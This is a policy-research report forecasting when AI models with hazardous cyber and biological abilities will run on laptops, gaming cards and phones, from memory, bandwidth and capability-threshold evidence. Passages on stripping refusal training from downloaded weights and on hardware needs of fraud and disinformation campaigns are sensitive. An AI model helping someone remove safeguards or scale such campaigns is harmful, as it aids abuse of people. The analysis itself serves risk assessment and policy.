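# Forecasting when AI models with hazardous capabilities will run on consumer and embedded hardware

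## The question, and what it takes to run a model on a device

The question is in roughly which year an artificial intelligence (AI) model that could seriously help a person do harm, for instance in cyberattacks or biology, will run on hardware an ordinary buyer can own. New abilities usually appear first in models large enough to fill a server in a data center. Smaller models reach the same abilities later, and eventually one is small enough for a gaming graphics card, a laptop or a phone. Meanwhile, the memory in these devices slowly gets larger and faster. A forecast of when an ability will reach a given kind of device has to combine both trends.

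Where a model runs determines who controls it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen requests, close the accounts of people who misuse it, quickly fix a fault for every user, or switch the model off. Once a copy is on someone else's device, the company cannot see what it does, update it or take it back. The device's owner can alter the copy, including any training that made it refuse harmful requests.

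In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND position paper, Puri (2026) thinks attackers may turn to small local models more often for these reasons, and notes that OpenAI has already shut down accounts that used its hosted models for cyberattacks. To test whether hardware would limit attackers, Puri broke historical cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images into the text, pictures and speech each required, and measured how much computing an AI model would need to produce them. A single older data-center chip or a single Apple desktop chip could handle most of the campaigns. Ten of the older chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the high estimates.

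The simulation assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out the campaigns, which Puri concedes nobody has fully shown. The result therefore shows only that consumer hardware can produce that much material. Forecasting whether a model that fits on this hardware is also capable enough to cause the harm is a separate and harder problem.

### What is in the file

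A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program splits text into tokens, which are a little shorter than a word on average, and uses all the tokens so far to compute which one should come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds, and each round uses the weights again.

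Training sets a model's weights by running it over trillions of tokens of text and adjusting the weights after each batch, which takes thousands of specialized chips and weeks or months. Running the finished model leaves the weights unchanged and takes far less computation. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text, and running takes about two per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. Training a model of 27 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (about what Meta used for its Llama 3 models) therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Processing 10 million tokens with the trained model takes about 5 × 10¹⁷, several million times fewer. A person who could never afford to train such a model can easily afford to run it if they can get a copy of the weights.

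Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. One example, used again below, is Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model released in April 2026.

Rules based on the amount of computing used in training tend to miss models of this size. As Puri points out, the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations. A 27-billion-parameter model would have to train on more than 60 trillion tokens to cross it. Lowering such thresholds would not easily fix this. The ordinary workloads Puri measured, such as protein structure prediction and the transcription of customer calls, each needed more computing than any of the simulated campaigns, so limits on computing tight enough to stop the campaigns would restrict ordinary users first.

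### Memory

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to sit in the device's fast memory. The space they need follows from how many there are and how many bits the device uses to store each one:

> memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory for the context

Developers generally publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB, which is too much for any gaming graphics card on sale. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely. At 8 bits the same model takes 27 GB, and at 4 bits it takes 13.5 GB. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the quantized model is a rounded copy of the original.

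Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than 4 bits per weight would imply. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, an article self-published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, gives 15 GB for Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits, or about 4.4 bits per weight. Some of the extra space stores scale factors, which small groups of weights share so that the 16 available values fall where they are most useful. The rest is used because people who quantize models prefer to keep a few sensitive layers at higher precision. As a rule of thumb, a gigabyte holds 1.8 billion parameters at 4 bits.

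Rounding reduces quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the usual loss from rounding to 4 bits at one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests on which this model scores 46. The loss is small, but forecasters can easily overlook it because the published score is for the full-precision model on a server, and the copy on the laptop is slightly worse. A later section covers how far below 4 bits one can go.

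The last term in the formula is working memory for the context, which is all the text the model is working with, including its instructions, the documents it has been given and everything it has generated so far. To avoid recomputing all of this for each new token, the program stores intermediate results for every token in what engineers call the KV cache. The cache's size depends on the model's design. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the program stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token in each of 80 layers, at 2 bytes per number, or about a third of a megabyte per token. A context of 10,000 tokens then takes 3.3 GB, and one of 64,000 tokens takes 21 GB, more than an entire quantized 27-billion-parameter model. Newer designs use less memory per token, but a model that fits on a device when answering short questions may still not fit when its context is long.

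### Speed

For each new token, the chip has to read through the weights it uses. Reading is slower than arithmetic on almost every consumer device, so the rate at which the chip can read its memory, the memory bandwidth, sets a limit:

> tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple's M5 Max laptop chip reads memory at up to 614 GB per second, and Apple (2026) says this bandwidth speeds up token generation. Qwen3.6 27B has to read 15 GB per token, so it can write at most about 40 tokens, or around 30 words, per second on this chip.

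A device's headline processing power is a poor guide to how fast it will generate text, because most of that power can sit idle while the chip waits for its memory. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page rates the company's top gaming card at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* lists the card's memory bandwidth as up to 1.8 terabytes per second, which caps the same model at 120 tokens per second. Producing 120 tokens takes about 6.5 trillion operations, or 0.2% of what the card is rated to do in a second. The rating is a best case at very low precision, but most of the card's arithmetic capacity would go unused even if the real figure were much lower.

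A laptop with the older M4 Max chip reaches roughly 60% to 90% of the ceiling when running a 70-billion-parameter model. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12 tokens per second for this setup. The chip reads 546 GB per second and the model takes about 40 GB at 4 bits, so the formula gives a little under 14 tokens per second. Long contexts widen the gap because the chip has to read the stored context as well as the weights for every token. On recent Max chips, the article reports a 30 to 50% loss of speed once the context passes about 10,000 tokens.

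Speed can also exceed the ceiling, because the formula assumes a single stream of text and one pass through the weights per token. A server answers many users at once, so each pass produces many tokens. A home user whose task splits into independent pieces can do the same on a smaller scale. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one pass, which helps most when the text is predictable. A model also processes input faster than it generates output, because the chip can handle many input tokens together. The simple formula is good enough for a rough forecast, but it underestimates speed in these cases.

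### Mixture of experts

The models discussed so far are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Many of its layers contain a large number of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them each time. Because the next token may need different experts, all of them have to stay in memory. The design therefore reduces the bytes read per token but not the model's total size.

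Two Qwen3.6 models illustrate the trade-off. The 35B A3B model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits it takes up 19 GB, compared with 15 GB for the dense 27B model, but generating each token requires reading only about 1.6 GB. Its maximum speed on the M5 Max is therefore more than 370 tokens per second, compared with about 40 for the dense model. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* scores the 35B model slightly lower, at 43 against 46.

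Actual speeds are probably well below that ceiling of 370. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and fills 63 GB. The formula gives about 200 tokens per second on the M4 Max, but the article reports 40 to 60. Part of the shortfall comes from layers that every token uses, which OpenAI left at higher precision, so the chip reads more data per token than the active parameter count implies. The rest is overhead, such as routing and reading the stored context, which takes up a much larger share of the time when the chip reads 3 GB of weights per token than when it reads 40 GB. Putting an active parameter count straight into the speed formula is therefore likely to give a result several times too high. Even so, gpt-oss-120B ran about five times as fast as the dense 70-billion-parameter model on the same chip.

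Activating only some of a model's parameters at a time doesn't reduce the memory it needs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. It would generate text quickly on a good laptop, but at 4 bits per parameter it needs 142 GB of memory, and the most any laptop in the article's comparison has is 128 GB. It fits only because a volunteer produced a version that stores most of the experts at about 2 bits per parameter, reducing the file to 80.8 GB.

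### Long tasks and patient users

In conversation, 5 tokens per second is tolerable, since most people read at about that speed. It becomes a problem when a model works as an agent, pursuing a goal through many steps by running programs, reading the results and trying again. Such work can use millions of tokens. A task that uses 10 million, roughly the length of 75 books, would take about 3 days at 40 tokens per second and 23 days at 5.

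Whether 23 days is too long depends on the task. A device used for fraud that imitates a voice on a live call has to keep up with speech, but much other work has no deadline. The machine can run unattended, and there is no charge per token. A laptop that draws the full 140 watts of its power adapter for 23 days uses about 78 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $16 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A user in a hurry can sometimes divide the work over several machines, and Puri considered most of the simulated campaigns easy to split in this way.

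Slowness hurts a patient user mainly when the model fails. Models often fail at long tasks, and a user who discovers after three weeks that an early step was wrong has lost three weeks. On a machine eight times as fast, the user could make eight attempts in that time and keep the best one. Speed therefore matters much more than the length of a single run suggests when the model completes a task only one time in five. When the model nearly always succeeds, or the user can check progress along the way, a slow device loses little except time. A device shouldn't be ruled out, then, just because it is too slow for pleasant chat.

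### The devices

Laptops vary widely in memory capacity and bandwidth. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* list 16 GB of memory at 153 GB per second for the cheapest M6 version, and up to 128 GB at 614 GB per second for the M5 Max. The main processor and the graphics processor share this memory, an arrangement called unified memory, so most of it can hold a model. In an ordinary gaming PC, the graphics card has its own, smaller memory, and a model too large for that memory runs much more slowly.

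Prices differ just as much. The 16 GB machine starts at $1,999 (Tsai 2026, *MacBook Pro (M6, 2026)*), and a touchscreen model with the M5 Pro chip and 24 GB starts at $2,899 (Charlton 2026, *Apple's New Touchscreen MacBook Pro Costs Up to $14,549*). The most expensive version, at $14,549, has an M5 Max chip and 128 GB, but it also includes a 16-terabyte drive (Adorno 2026, *How Much Would It Cost To Max Out The New OLED MacBook*), so its price overstates the cost of the memory alone.

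Graphics cards are harder to price because their prices are changing quickly. Nvidia announced the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, at $1,999. On September 1, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* found the cheapest one in the United States at $4,999, and the headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* reports prices hitting $9,000. At the bottom of the range, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found the RTX 5050 selling from $420 in the United States, up from $310 a month earlier. A shortage of memory chips is behind much of the increase, and ABC News' *Apple increases prices for Macs and iPads* (2026) links that shortage to the AI boom. The section on device trends covers the shortage separately because it matters to the forecast.

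Makers of phones and small boards often leave bandwidth out of their specifications, but it can be calculated by multiplying the number of data lines in the memory by the bits each line carries per second, then dividing by 8 to get bytes. The RTX 5090 has 512 lines at 28 billion bits per second, which gives the 1.8 terabytes per second. A recent flagship phone has 64 lines at 9.6 billion bits per second, or about 77 GB per second.

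In the table, usable memory is an estimate of the memory left for a model after the system's own use. The largest model is a dense model at 4 bits that leaves a tenth of usable memory for context, and the last column gives the upper limit on that model's speed. The figures for the phone, the single-board computer and the microcontroller are round numbers for typical hardware.

| Device class and example | US price | Usable memory (total) | Bandwidth | Largest 4-bit model | Tokens per second, at most |
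|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card, top: RTX 5090 | $5,000–9,000 (September 2026) | 30 GB (32) | 1,800 GB/s | 49 billion | 65 |
| Gaming card, entry: RTX 5050 | $420 | 7 GB (8) | 320 GB/s | 11 billion | 50 |
| Laptop, top: MacBook Pro, M5 Max | up to $14,549 with largest drive | 110 GB (128) | 614 GB/s | 180 billion | 6 |
| Laptop, middle: MacBook Pro, M5 Pro | $2,899 | 18 GB (24) | 307 GB/s | 29 billion | 19 |
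| Laptop, base: MacBook Pro, M6 | $1,999 | 11 GB (16) | 153 GB/s | 18 billion | 15 |
| Phone: iPhone 17 Pro (2025) | $1,099 at launch | 6 GB (12) | 77 GB/s | 10 billion | 14 |
| Single-board computer: Raspberry Pi 5 | $120 at launch (2025) | 14 GB (16) | 17 GB/s | 23 billion | 1.3 |
| Microcontroller: ESP32-S3 | under $10 | 7 MB (8) | 0.16 GB/s | 11 million | 25 |

The best laptop can hold a model nearly four times as large as the best gaming card can, but when each runs the largest dense model it can hold, the laptop generates text about a tenth as fast. Mixture-of-experts models suit large-memory laptops well because they need a lot of memory but use only a small part of it at a time. The gaming card is better for dense models that fit within 30 GB, but it can't run gpt-oss-120B unless part of the model is stored in slower memory elsewhere in the computer.

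The Raspberry Pi, a bare computer on a board the size of a playing card, can hold a larger model than the phone or the cheapest MacBook Pro can, because its small operating system leaves most of the memory free. The Pi would need about three months to generate 10 million tokens with that model.

A microcontroller is the chip inside a thermostat or a smart plug, and its memory is measured in megabytes. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.6 27B is more than two thousand times too large for the microcontroller in the table. The speed in that row is also the least reliable in the table, because arithmetic speed may limit such a small processor more than memory bandwidth does.

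### What "locally runnable" means

A model is locally runnable on a device class if it fits in the device's usable memory and generates output fast enough to finish the task in an acceptable time.

Other authors use simpler tests. Puri counts any model under 30 billion parameters as low-compute, reasoning that such models increasingly run on cheap hardware. This cutoff is easy to apply to a long list of models, but it excludes gpt-oss-120B, which runs quickly on an expensive laptop, and includes Qwen3.6 27B, which no phone in the table could hold. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* specifies a device and a minimum speed of 5 tokens per second. This is a better test, though it sets the same minimum speed for a live phone call as for a month of unattended work.

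Running the 10-million-token task on Qwen3.6 27B illustrates the fuller definition. If the user can wait a month, the model is locally runnable on the RTX 5090 (just under a day at the speed ceiling), the M5 Max laptop (3 days) and the M5 Pro laptop with 24 GB (about 6 days). If the task must be done in two days, only the RTX 5090 qualifies. The base laptop, the phone and the Raspberry Pi don't qualify at any deadline, because the weights do not fit in memory. A user can meet the time condition by waiting longer, but there is little way around the memory condition except running the weights from storage, which is very slow. Most of the forecasting in later sections is therefore about model size, with speed as a check.

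The definition doesn't specify which machine should represent its class, and the choice can move a forecast date by years. The largest model that fits on the best MacBook Pro is ten times the size of the largest that fits on the base one. Far more people own something like the base MacBook Pro or a MacBook Air, which has started at $1,299 since June 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Apple announces significant price increases for MacBooks, iPads, more*). The best machine on sale is the right one to use if the worry is a single determined person with money. A forecast concerned with how many people could misuse a model on a computer they already have should use an ordinary machine, which gives a later date.

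## Which abilities count as hazardous

A forecaster predicting when a hazardous model will run on a laptop first has to define what the model must be able to do, and that definition has to stay fixed for years while models change. The forecaster can adopt one of the capability thresholds that AI developers publish, which are levels of ability at which they judge that a model adds seriously to the risk of harm, or choose a score on a test of hazard-related knowledge. Researchers can also measure how much a model helps people, called uplift, by giving it to some people and not to others and comparing what they achieve. In biology, these methods gave three different answers about the leading models of mid-2025.

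### Thresholds set by developers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

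Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats that model as past CB-1 but short of CB-2. In November the company decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also fell short of CB-2.

These verdicts rest on judgment rather than a formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the previous version, describes how specialists in biological and chemical defense worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4, so the verdict on CB-2 is probably right, but ratings this scattered give little indication of how far away the threshold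 is.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these documents, makes the same complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have changed the verdict. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives no figure that would count as crossing the threshold, so readers cannot tell whether 15 days is close. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

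The threshold's wording has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and a later version introduced the test of replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" among the changes to its policy. A model could plausibly meet one version and not the other, so a forecast of "CB-2 on a laptop" is ambiguous unless it specifies the wording.

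Dates are also uncertain because developers act before they are sure that a model has a hazardous ability. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help described by the lower threshold, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In July of that year, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat its new agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. More than a year later, Anthropic still finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the much stronger Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1. The year 2025 is therefore best read as the earliest plausible date for that ability, and the true date could be much later.

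For forecasting small models, the biggest drawback of expert evaluation is the time it takes. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the verdict on Mythos 5.1, highlights how much that verdict depended on labor-intensive evaluations. Nobody convenes a panel of weapons specialists for each new 27-billion-parameter model released for download.

### Test scores

A test is easy to repeat, and anyone with access to the questions can give it to a model of any size. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images, also has a human baseline. Experts average 0.221, and Anthropic considers a model notable if it matches that score. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

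Small differences in the score mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. A larger concern is that the score may not track the hazard at all. Anthropic plans to drop another of its automated biology tests because it is increasingly unsure that good results on it would mean success in a real laboratory.

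One remedy is to test people using the model instead of the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and a little over 17% with models, roughly a 3.5-fold increase (the paper's figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio). The two groups did about equally well on one long virology exercise. All the tasks were done at a computer, so the study doesn't show how much models help with the physical work of making a biological weapon.

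### Measured uplift

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could use language models. That half had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

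Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. They also generally got further through the work, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

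So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so the result doesn't prove that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only 36% of the time. They had planned for far more finishers. Subject-matter experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them. Those predictions were too high for both groups and badly wrong about the gap between them.

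The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Later models, or users with more practice, might do better. However, the trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

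CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. A trial of undergraduates can't show how much a model helps trained scientists.

In the summer of 2025, the best models were outscoring experts on biology tests, and two developers were taking precautions in case their models had reached a dangerous level. But in a trial, novices using such models were no more likely to finish the core laboratory work than novices without them. One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift. Whether the hazardous ability existed by then therefore depends on the measure. It existed judging by the test scores, may have existed judging by the developers' precautions, and had not yet appeared judging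 by the trial.

Uplift is the measure closest to what people worry about, but a trial takes months and requires a staffed laboratory, and the models in this one were out of date before the results came out. A workable compromise is to take the first model that a developer treated as past a threshold, note its score on a hazard-related test, and forecast when a model small enough for the device will match that score. Given what Hong and colleagues found, a date forecast this way is more likely to be too early than too late.

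### How much model each harm needs

Biological weapons are among the harms that require the most capable models. Other harms require far less capability, and some require only models that ordinary computers could run years ago. Puri gives the example of DeepNude, a 2019 program that used a lightweight image model to make fake nude images of real people. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week.

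Studies that Puri collects suggest a rough order of abilities by the model size they require. In one study, people could tell synthetic speech from real speech only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing, and one of the models used had fewer than 10 million parameters. People did about as well at spotting fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters. In written political persuasion, open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters outperformed a human control group and matched many larger models.

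The evidence on fraudulent email is less direct. Claude 3.5 wrote messages as persuasive as those of human experts, and several open-weight models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. These votes don't measure the ability to deceive, so they are only suggestive evidence that the open-weight models can match Claude 3.5 at writing fraudulent email. Cyberattacks that a model carries out largely by itself require still more capability, and a later section covers the open-weight model GLM-5.3's results on tests of such attacks.

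Puri based the scale of the four simulated campaigns on real cases, so that each would match a known amount of damage. The email fraud follows one that cost the network-equipment company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015, and the disinformation campaign follows a network of automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. Puri then ran the simulation many times with different assumptions about scale and model size. The last column below shows how fast a device would need to be under those assumptions.

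| Simulated campaign | Output | Time allowed | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | 2,500–25,000 messages of 100–500 tokens | 15–30 days | 0.1–10 tokens per second |
| Disinformation | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days | 1–8 tokens per second |
| Voice cloning, live | replies of 10–30 tokens, plus speech recognition and synthesis | 1–2 seconds per reply | at least 5–30 tokens per second |
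| Fake images | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days | one image every 30–115 seconds |

The cheapest gaming card in the earlier device table can run an 11-billion-parameter model at up to 50 tokens per second, which is fast enough to produce all the text in these campaigns if a model of that size writes well enough. Puri also raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work the simulation left out, such as researching victims or reasoning at length before writing. Email fraud would then need nearly 100 tokens per second at most, which a top gaming card, or several cheaper machines sharing the work, could still produce. Puri therefore concludes that consumer hardware can handle nearly all the campaigns.

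That conclusion is better supported than Puri's claim that all five ordinary workloads took more computing than any campaign, which the paper's own figures contradict. The smallest disinformation campaign produces 2.5 million tokens with a 2-billion-parameter model, or 10¹⁶ operations at the usual two operations per parameter for each token. The paper's estimates are 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations for a day of transcribing calls at a 20-seat call center and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for a day of screening email at a 1,000-person organization, both less than the campaign. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins, at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, is in the same range as the largest text campaigns, and only training a recommendation system, at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹, clearly exceeds them all. The practical point still holds, because a limit on computing that stopped the large campaigns would also stop a single protein experiment.

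It is harder to show that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough, and Puri concedes that this is unproven. The studies above tested separate parts of a campaign, such as a voice or a persuasive message, and none had a small model run one from start to finish.

Puri argues that small models will soon be good enough if they aren't already, citing data on more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's scores on six general tests of skills such as mathematics, answering science questions and following instructions. For each date, Puri then took all the models that had passed a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. It also fell substantially for the other averages, which ranged from 30% to 50%.

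Several things limit how widely this result applies. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, so the trend describes middling ability. Puri consulted many of the cited web pages in May 2025, which suggests that "the past year" runs from about 2024 to early 2025. The measure also depends on which models people choose to upload, since many small uploads would lower the size even if the smallest model able to reach the score stayed the same. None of the six tests covers a hazardous ability. A later section compares the tenfold figure with other estimates of the shrink rate.

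### When defenders have better models

The discussion so far treats a hazardous ability as a fixed level. By the time a laptop can run a model at that level, the largest developers will have much stronger models, and people disagree about whether this makes the laptop model less dangerous.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply the main argument. They describe a model's performance as the result of two conversions. Hardware turns money into arithmetic operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

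> performance = algorithms(hardware(money spent on training))

Each year, a dollar buys more computation, and a given amount of computation produces better performance. The access effect is the resulting fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is the rise in the performance that a fixed sum of money buys. Someone with $1,000 to spend could train a much better program in 2021 than in 2017.

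Their argument is about the cost of training, but it also applies to running models if device memory replaces money as the constraint. Laptops eventually run models that once needed a server, but by then servers run better ones. Large developers therefore tend to encounter a dangerous ability first, and they still have stronger models when it reaches everyone else. They could use this lead for defense, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

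If stronger models can defend against laptop models, the threshold that matters is relative. A forecaster would then estimate when the best laptop model will come within some distance in capability of the best model defending against it. That might never happen, even if laptop models pass every fixed threshold.

Software is the most favorable case for this view, because one fix can protect everybody who installs it. Even there, the lead helps defenders only if they act on it. A company that hasn't updated its software is still exposed to a flaw that was found months earlier with a better model. Puri cites surveys in which organizations struggle to deal with AI threats because they lack staff, money or incentives.

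The argument weakens further when performance on a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which better technology could add almost nothing and latecomers caught up. Political persuasion may be close to such a ceiling, if a 7-billion-parameter model does persuade as well as many larger ones. Defenders would then gain little from writing more persuasive messages of their own, so they would need models that are better at detecting or countering the attackers' messages.

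The argument may fail altogether in biology. Pilz and colleagues accept that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker. Puri likewise argues that using AI to help design a weapon could be much easier than using it to produce a vaccine and get it to a whole population. A stronger model might design the vaccine sooner, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it. The most helpful protections here depend little on whose model is better. Puri suggests guarding the materials and datasets that an attacker would need, and the low completion rates in the trial by Hong and colleagues suggest that laboratory skill was still a serious barrier in 2025.

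A fixed threshold is therefore the right target for biological weapons, since a relative one alone would understate the risk. For cyberattacks, it makes sense to forecast both when an ability will reach a device and how far ahead the defenders' models will be on that date. Pilz and colleagues add that protective measures depend on the length of the lag between a large developer's discovery of a harmful ability and its spread to people who would misuse it. A later section covers how long this lag has been so far.

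### Whether equal scores mean equal hazard

A forecast based on a test score assumes that a small model with a given score is as dangerous as the large model that first reached it. This may be wrong for several reasons, some of which imply an earlier date and others a later one.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Some of the scores Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals lowered the results. That kind of version is the right one to test when a model can be downloaded, since the device's owner can remove the refusals. Safeguards on a company's servers offer even less protection once other people have the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone who had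 the weights would therefore have the abilities of both.

Tuning to tests has the opposite effect. Developers can train a model on material that resembles a well-known test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Puri notes that many people suspect this of the models in the leaderboard data. If small models have been tuned this way more than the large models they are compared with, a forecast based on their scores will be too early. Tests with private questions are less vulnerable to this. Small models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts than at reasoning (covered in a later section), so a small and a large model can have the same average score but quite different strengths.

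A model's hazardous abilities also depend on its training. A developer can filter documents about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, so that the model never learns their contents. The model may still do well on general tests, in which case its general score overstates the hazard. Companies can also leave out training aimed at a dangerous field. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), thinks that model is weaker than Anthropic's Mythos line at cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. On the virology test, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are only a few hundredths apart, and which is ahead depends on the version of the test. If Mowshowitz is right about biology, the virology test doesn't measure the difference between the two models.

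Filtering training data is a more fragile safeguard in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. The owner can paste the missing documents into the model's context or train it further on them, and no company can notice. Both methods require the user to find and recognize the right material, which a novice is likely to struggle with and a trained scientist is not. A filtered model on a laptop might therefore reach a hazardous level for experts well before it does for beginners, even though its test score is the same for both.

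## How fast devices improve at a given price

Models shrink much faster than devices improve, and the amount of memory a dollar buys has been falling since late 2025.

### Two laws of falling cost

Forecasters have two standard ways of extrapolating hardware prices. Moore's law was originally an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, it has cost falling by the same percentage every year:

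> cost after t years = cost today × e^(−mt)

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied this version to 53 technologies. Costs tended to fall exponentially, at a rate m that differed between technologies.

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of airplane production. It ties cost to how much the industry has made so far, whatever the date:

> cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

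According to the experience curve, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls 20% per doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b = 0.32. How fast cost falls each year depends on how long a doubling takes. When cumulative production grows 20% a year, it doubles every 3.8 years, and each year multiplies the cost by 1.2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.94, a fall of about 6%.

In practice the two laws are hard to tell apart. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested them on 62 technologies, including beer and transistors. It fitted each law to the data up to a past date, then compared the law's forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are close because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost that falls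 as e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with m = bg.

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory in computers and phones, fits this pattern well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 37 years of DRAM data, in which cumulative production grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year and b was 0.68. At those values the price should have fallen 35% a year, and it fell 36%. The two laws would have given clearly different predictions only if the growth rate of production had changed a lot.

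### Computation, memory and bandwidth

Most published trends concern computation per dollar. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Its earlier estimate for leading AI chips was 30% a year, and its *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that graphics processors' performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, or grew about 32% a year.

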